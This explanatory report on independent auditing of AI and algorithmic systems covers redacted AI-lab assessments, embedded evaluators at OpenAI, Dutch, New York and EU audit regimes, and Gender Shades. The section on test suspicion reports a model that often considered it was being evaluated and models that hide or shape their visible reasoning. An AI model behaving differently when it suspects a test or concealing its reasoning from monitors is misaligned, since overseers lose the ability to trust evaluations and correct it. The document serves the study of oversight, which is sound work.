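According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the factor might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated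 a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the limit of two. A sharp threshold makes this omission easy. If the uncertainty is even 10% either way, an estimate of 1.97 is compatible with anything from about 1.8 to 2.2, so a company can't tell from it whether the true value is above or below two.

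METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that auditors given this kind of access may be unable to publish much of their evidence. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions had been made, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

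Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, which is much better than not knowing that any evidence is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement, because nobody outside the two organisations can check how it got from the evidence to the conclusion, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Having to trust the auditor's judgement is a bigger problem here than in financial auditing, where the auditor follows an established method.

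### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
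| Goodfire | What goes on inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets the priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are | Six weeks, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

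The assessors can see things that a normal customer can't. According to OpenAI's description in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research gets unreleased models, earlier versions saved during training, training data and records of flagged behaviour for the first stage of its work. METR can look for failures in the training run that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. This design is stronger than reviewing the company's report, because METR examines what the model did rather than the company's description of it.

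However, the access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls it "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticises two restrictions in particular. None of the assessors can read the staff's internal messages, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list.

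Von Arx says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. A list of approved contacts makes this less likely, since the people most worried about a problem may not be on it. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo Research also may not publish information from these conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule prevents a misunderstanding in an informal conversation from becoming a published finding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over unfavorable testimony. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

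OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask for a delay, as its principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but the public gains little from waiting if the report concludes that the company's own tests are poor.

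Transluce describes its conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings.

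The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it cannot publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, although its staff may examine at least one. The public will therefore learn least about the period before release, even though learning about that period was the main reason for placing evaluators inside the company. Transluce was due to start in early December and hopes for broader access in 2027.

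Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of the promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than independent assessment. That seems fair, because the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers. A developer can benefit a lot from such work, but outsiders shouldn't count it as a fourth independent opinion.

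### When the model suspects a test

Deep access matters more because an AI system can behave differently under audit than in use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

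This undermines the statistics of an ordinary test. If such a model completes 299 randomly chosen tasks without misbehaving, testers could normally conclude with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of tasks of that kind. But if the model considered that it might be in a test in 96% of them, only about 12 tasks remain in which it did not, and 12 tasks without misbehaviour rule out only rates above 22%. To get 299 tasks without that suspicion, the testers would need to run about 7,500, and even those 299 might be unrepresentative because the model may become suspicious mainly in the most serious situations.

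The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. It may have behaved the same way without that suspicion. It would also help to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it does so in 96% of real tasks too, the test conditions resemble real use in this respect and the results may carry over, but they may not if it rarely does.

Testers can count such suspicions only if the model expresses them. The institute also found that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. The true share could therefore be higher than 96%. Anthropic's August report likewise lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

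Auditors can respond by relying less on staged tests and more on records of what models did in real work. One of the claims that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI is that models have not tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. The evidence has to come from the company's logs, so auditors need the kind of access that developers are most reluctant to give. Monitoring software can miss misbehaviour, so auditors also need to read a random sample of records, including some that never set off an alarm.

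### Protecting secrets without weakening the audit

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Anthropic mentions commercially sensitive details about training and computing power, as well as information that could help malicious users. But secrecy can also go too far. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

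An auditor with deep access also becomes a target for attackers. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called the incidents near misses and spent more on security. The risk of theft grows as more organisations hold the same secrets, because a thief needs to breach only the least secure one.

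This is a strong argument for keeping sensitive material on the developer's premises, as both Anthropic and OpenAI do, but a much weaker one for withholding it from auditors altogether. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The rest of the team would have to rely on what those members reported, but the company would no longer be the only one judging the material.

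For material too sensitive even for that, Brundage and colleagues propose that an AI system could read it and give the auditors a summary or analysis. A summary can leave out the decisive sentence, especially if the audited company supplies the model that writes it. The auditors could test for this by hiding known problems in the documents. If the system reports all 20 planted problems, they can be 95% confident that it overlooks fewer than 14% of similar problems, though it might still overlook other kinds.

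Another compromise is to give the full report to the board and, in some cases, a regulator, and to publish a redacted version. This works only if the people who read the full report are willing and able to act on it. A regulator is better suited to this role than a board, which has its own interest in the company's success.

Evaluators have also begun to agree on minimum conditions for their work. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document how it worked at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the standard requires evaluators to have a public policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. Under its policy, Transluce distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which have a specific technical fix and which attackers could soon exploit, from flaws in a model's behaviour. It handles the security vulnerabilities much like other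 software vulnerabilities and tells the developer before publishing. Because this delay is tied to a concrete danger, a company can't easily use it to postpone criticism.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that better terms of access are enough. She argues that people talk about verifying and auditing before they have settled what to verify. No established method can measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Good scores may only show that training taught a model to do well on the tests. She concludes that more of the evidence has to be public, because a field can't develop standards from judgements that others can't examine.

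Her objection is stronger than the complaint that auditors see too little. Readers could challenge the verdict on the emotion model because its developers had published the results, but outsiders cannot challenge METR's redacted evidence in the same way. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Companies could publish much more without revealing how they train their models. They could release the test procedures, the number of cases, the failures and the rules for counting them. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions is that the information could speed up competitors, but this becomes less convincing as the methods age. Evaluators could therefore agree on a release date for each redacted passage before they start, and let the company extend it only if it publicly explains why.

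## What have audits found, and what have they changed?

Government auditors usually have an easier job than METR had at Anthropic, because they can demand records by law and decide for themselves what to publish.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, one of the institutions behind the public auditors' catalogue, published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, which covered nine algorithms at nine government organisations. The Court chose systems in current use, both simple and complex, and looked for those with a large impact on people and businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use.

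The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three of the nine algorithms met every requirement. The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors used the framework they had developed in 2021. It covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as access rights, and it considers ethical questions in each of these areas.

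| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether applicants are medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are in order | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
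| Migration directorate | Checks whether foreigners are already registered | No agreement with the contractor on who is responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses passport photographs | Same gap, no data protection assessment, and no way to verify the results independently |
| Enterprise agency | Assesses claims for COVID-19 support | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax office | Awards housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
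| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

Six organisations didn't know which of their staff could access the algorithm and its data. Testing the outputs would not have revealed this, even though anyone with access could have changed a record.

The auditors deliberately looked for risky systems, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are deficient. It is also about how well the organisations controlled their algorithms, so it doesn't show how many people wrongly lost or received a benefit.

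The state secretary for digitisation took immediate action and promised to work with the organisations on the faults. The auditors found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because they seemed to contradict her intentions.

In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. They had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems, and only 5% appeared in the public Algorithm Register. The auditors also noticed that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. These findings show that basic risk assessment was far from routine two years later, but the study did not retest the original nine, so it doesn't show whether the six organisations repaired their faults.

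### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires private employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for differences by sex and race. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The New York law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

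For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have used one in a way the law doesn't cover. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers using identical software could therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it didn't apply to them. An outsider can count the employers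 that comply but not those that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

Employers also have a reason to keep a bad result to themselves. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day per violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but that may be due more to which employers publish than to how fair hiring tools are.

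Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios for different combinations of sex and race, which helps reconcile the two results. If every audit had 30 ratios, and each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

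Many of the published ratios are also unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool advances half the men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the rate for women would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. In the same kind of worst case, 70% of the published ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check this way might be below 0.8. They consider that case unlikely. If the missing applicants resemble the known ones, the share below 0.8 is 28%.

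Some auditors used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the law allows if there isn't enough real data. At least one generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so large groups will get similar results whatever the real tool does.

For tools that give applicants a score, the auditor reports how many people in each group score above the median. Few employers interview half of all applicants, so this measure can miss a disparity among those they do interview. If 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33.

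### Who enforced the New York law?

New York City's consumer and worker protection agency relied on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the agency's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about AI hiring tools never reached the agency. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how employers behave.

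The agency had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' published audits and found at least 17 potential violations. The agency had not followed its own workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

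### Yearly audits of large platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. Some of their duties under the DSA concern recommender systems, the models that select what each user sees, and the risks these systems create for society. Many other duties, such as providing a contact point for users, have little to do with machine learning.

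KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it is not a neutral observer.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a report | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
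| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

A platform that fails a single duty gets a negative overall opinion, so the overall opinion hardly distinguishes good platforms from bad ones. The results for individual duties are more informative. For example, in 43% of the second-round reports, auditors gave a negative opinion on whether the platform promptly tells people what it decided about content they reported and how they can appeal.

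The fall from 11% to 6% may reflect real improvement, since companies had a year to act on the first auditors' comments. But four services were new in the second round, and the percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose a platform fails 11 of its 100 duties. If its next auditor reaches no conclusion on six of those 11, only five of the remaining 94 opinions are negative, and the failure rate drops to about 5% without any change at the platform.

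In the first round of DSA audits, X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. X had told FTI that it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but failed to produce it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the European Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. For the second round, X hired BDO. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold judgement in many cases where the Commission is investigating, and that BDO did so. The change of auditor removed the independent opinion on the duties where the Commission suspected a breach, although changing auditors is legal and some EU rules for other audits require it.

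Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks. At least three recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs an additional assessment, but did not say whether a particular feature should have had one. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also criticises auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law or to assess societal risks in depth, especially those of recommender systems.

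The third round is still coming out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Despite these public findings, Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its whole site. It argues that doing so would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy, but FTI rejected these reasons.

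On 4 December 2026 the European Commission began collecting feedback for an evaluation of the Digital Services Act, which it wants to finish by November 2027. *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* gives examples of the provisions the Commission will examine, and the audits are not among those examples.

### Do companies improve after an audit?

The best-known evidence that audits lead to changes comes from face analysis. The 2018 Gender Shades audit showed how badly three companies' programs classified darker-skinned women. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested the programs again with the same photographs of parliamentarians, along with programs from two companies that the first audit had not covered.

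| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. This timing, and the large gap between most of them and the two newcomers, suggest that bad publicity had an effect.

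The comparison doesn't prove that publicity caused the improvement, because nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's error rates at the time of the first audit. If Amazon's had fallen from 50% to 31.4%, it would have improved by about as much as Microsoft did, without any publicity. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't assign the companies to the two groups at random, so the three companies in the first audit may have been about to update their programs anyway. IBM's final error rate was only 5.5 percentage points lower than Kairos's.

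Errors fell most for darker-skinned women, the group at the centre of the audit, but this could have happened without the audit. The programs already made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men, so any general improvement would have shown up mainly in the groups with more errors. And because the retest used the same photographs, the companies could have prepared for that kind of picture in particular. A stronger study would test ten companies, publish the results of five chosen at random, and test all ten again with new photographs. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors used random assignment, so its evidence that better audits change behaviour is more convincing.

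Similar evidence on the newer audit laws is scarce. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues could match 13 reports from 2023 with their 2024 successors. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether a ratio changed because the employer had changed the tool or because different people had applied. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who examined DSA audit reports on three duties concerning algorithms, note that little is known about how well these audits ensure compliance.

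### Would a second auditor reach the same verdict?

None of the audits in New York or under the DSA included a planned test in which two auditors independently examined the same system, so the evidence on whether auditors agree is indirect, and it isn't encouraging. The city agency and the Comptroller reached very different results for the same 32 companies. The difference probably came more from the agency's careless procedure than from honest disagreement, but an employer would still have passed or failed depending on which office checked.

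Auditors can also apply a simple formula differently. An impact ratio divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so it shouldn't exceed 1. Yet 54% of the New York audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.70, below the four-fifths threshold, if the small group can serve as the comparison, and 0.84, above the threshold, if it can't.

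The platform auditors treated the Commission's investigations inconsistently too. According to KPMG, X received a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, although it received no negative opinion on any individual duty. The auditors for Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion.

Results can change a lot between rounds even when the auditor stays the same. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first round and the highest share of any service in the second. Albert reports that only X and AliExpress, among the original 19 services, had changed auditors, so Wikipedia had the same one in both rounds. Wikipedia's compliance may have got worse, or its auditor may have become stricter. Part of the jump may also come from KPMG's counting method, since Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the law and KPMG counted each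 verdict once for every duty in the article.

### What makes an audit matter?

| Audit | Who publishes | Standard | Who can force a change | Auditor's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch algorithms | The auditors | Basic requirements, set in advance | Ministers, under pressure from parliament | Government records |
| New York hiring tools | The employer | A defined ratio without a minimum | A city agency that waited for complaints | Often limited |
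| DSA platforms | The platform | Broad duties, with detailed guidelines on minors since 2025 | The European Commission | Company records and tests |
| Gender Shades | The auditors | Error rates by group | Nobody | Queries only |

The duty to publish worked poorly in New York because employers decided for themselves whether it applied to their audits. The Gender Shades researchers, by contrast, could publish without the companies' consent. New York City has a similar problem with its own agencies, which it relies on to report the AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register, run by the enforcing agency, that every employer must sign before using a tool. This would at least make missing audits visible.

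A specific standard seems to help as well. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors online. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their own procedures with these guidelines, which they had not done in the previous year's reports. Snapchat, for example, added the risk that criminals recruit children on its platform. These changes in what companies write down don't necessarily make children safer, but the guidelines give auditors something more specific to check than a general duty to reduce risks.

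An enforcer matters most when a company rejects an audit's findings, as X and Pornhub did. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, but it based the decision on its own investigation. Platforms would find it harder to ignore an adverse opinion if the Commission routinely asked them to justify every recommendation they refuse.

Auditors don't always need more access. Queries were enough for Gender Shades, though they wouldn't have exposed the Dutch organisations' weak access controls. These cases differ in too many ways to show how much each feature contributes. Gender Shades had no enforcer, yet it was followed by the clearest improvement, perhaps because the fault was embarrassing and easy to understand.

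### Audits as cover

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a bad system look acceptable. New York provides several examples. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't seem to include the number of applicants in each group. Another tool's dashboard showed every result in green, but the results came only from test data. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this auditor in which a tool had failed anything.

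An audit can also draw attention to an easily repaired fault and away from a larger question. If the Dutch police checked their forecasting system for bias, they would meet the requirement they had missed. But a list of basic requirements can't settle the political question of whether the police should send patrols where a model predicts crime.

Defenders of audits can reply that companies praised their own products long before anyone audited them, and that a published audit gives critics something to check. Researchers discovered the random scores and the missing applicants only because the law forced employers to publish. X has since hired another auditor, but FTI's report on X is still public, so anyone can read what the company failed to produce.

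This reply is convincing only if the published report gives enough detail for an outsider to repeat the calculation. A passing result published without applicant numbers helps the vendor advertise but gives critics almost nothing to check. Gerchick and colleagues therefore want clear, published rules for when an auditor may draw an overall conclusion. One such rule could be that no tool passes if the missing applicants could push a ratio below 0.8. Under that rule, many tools now advertised as having a clean audit would need better data to pass.
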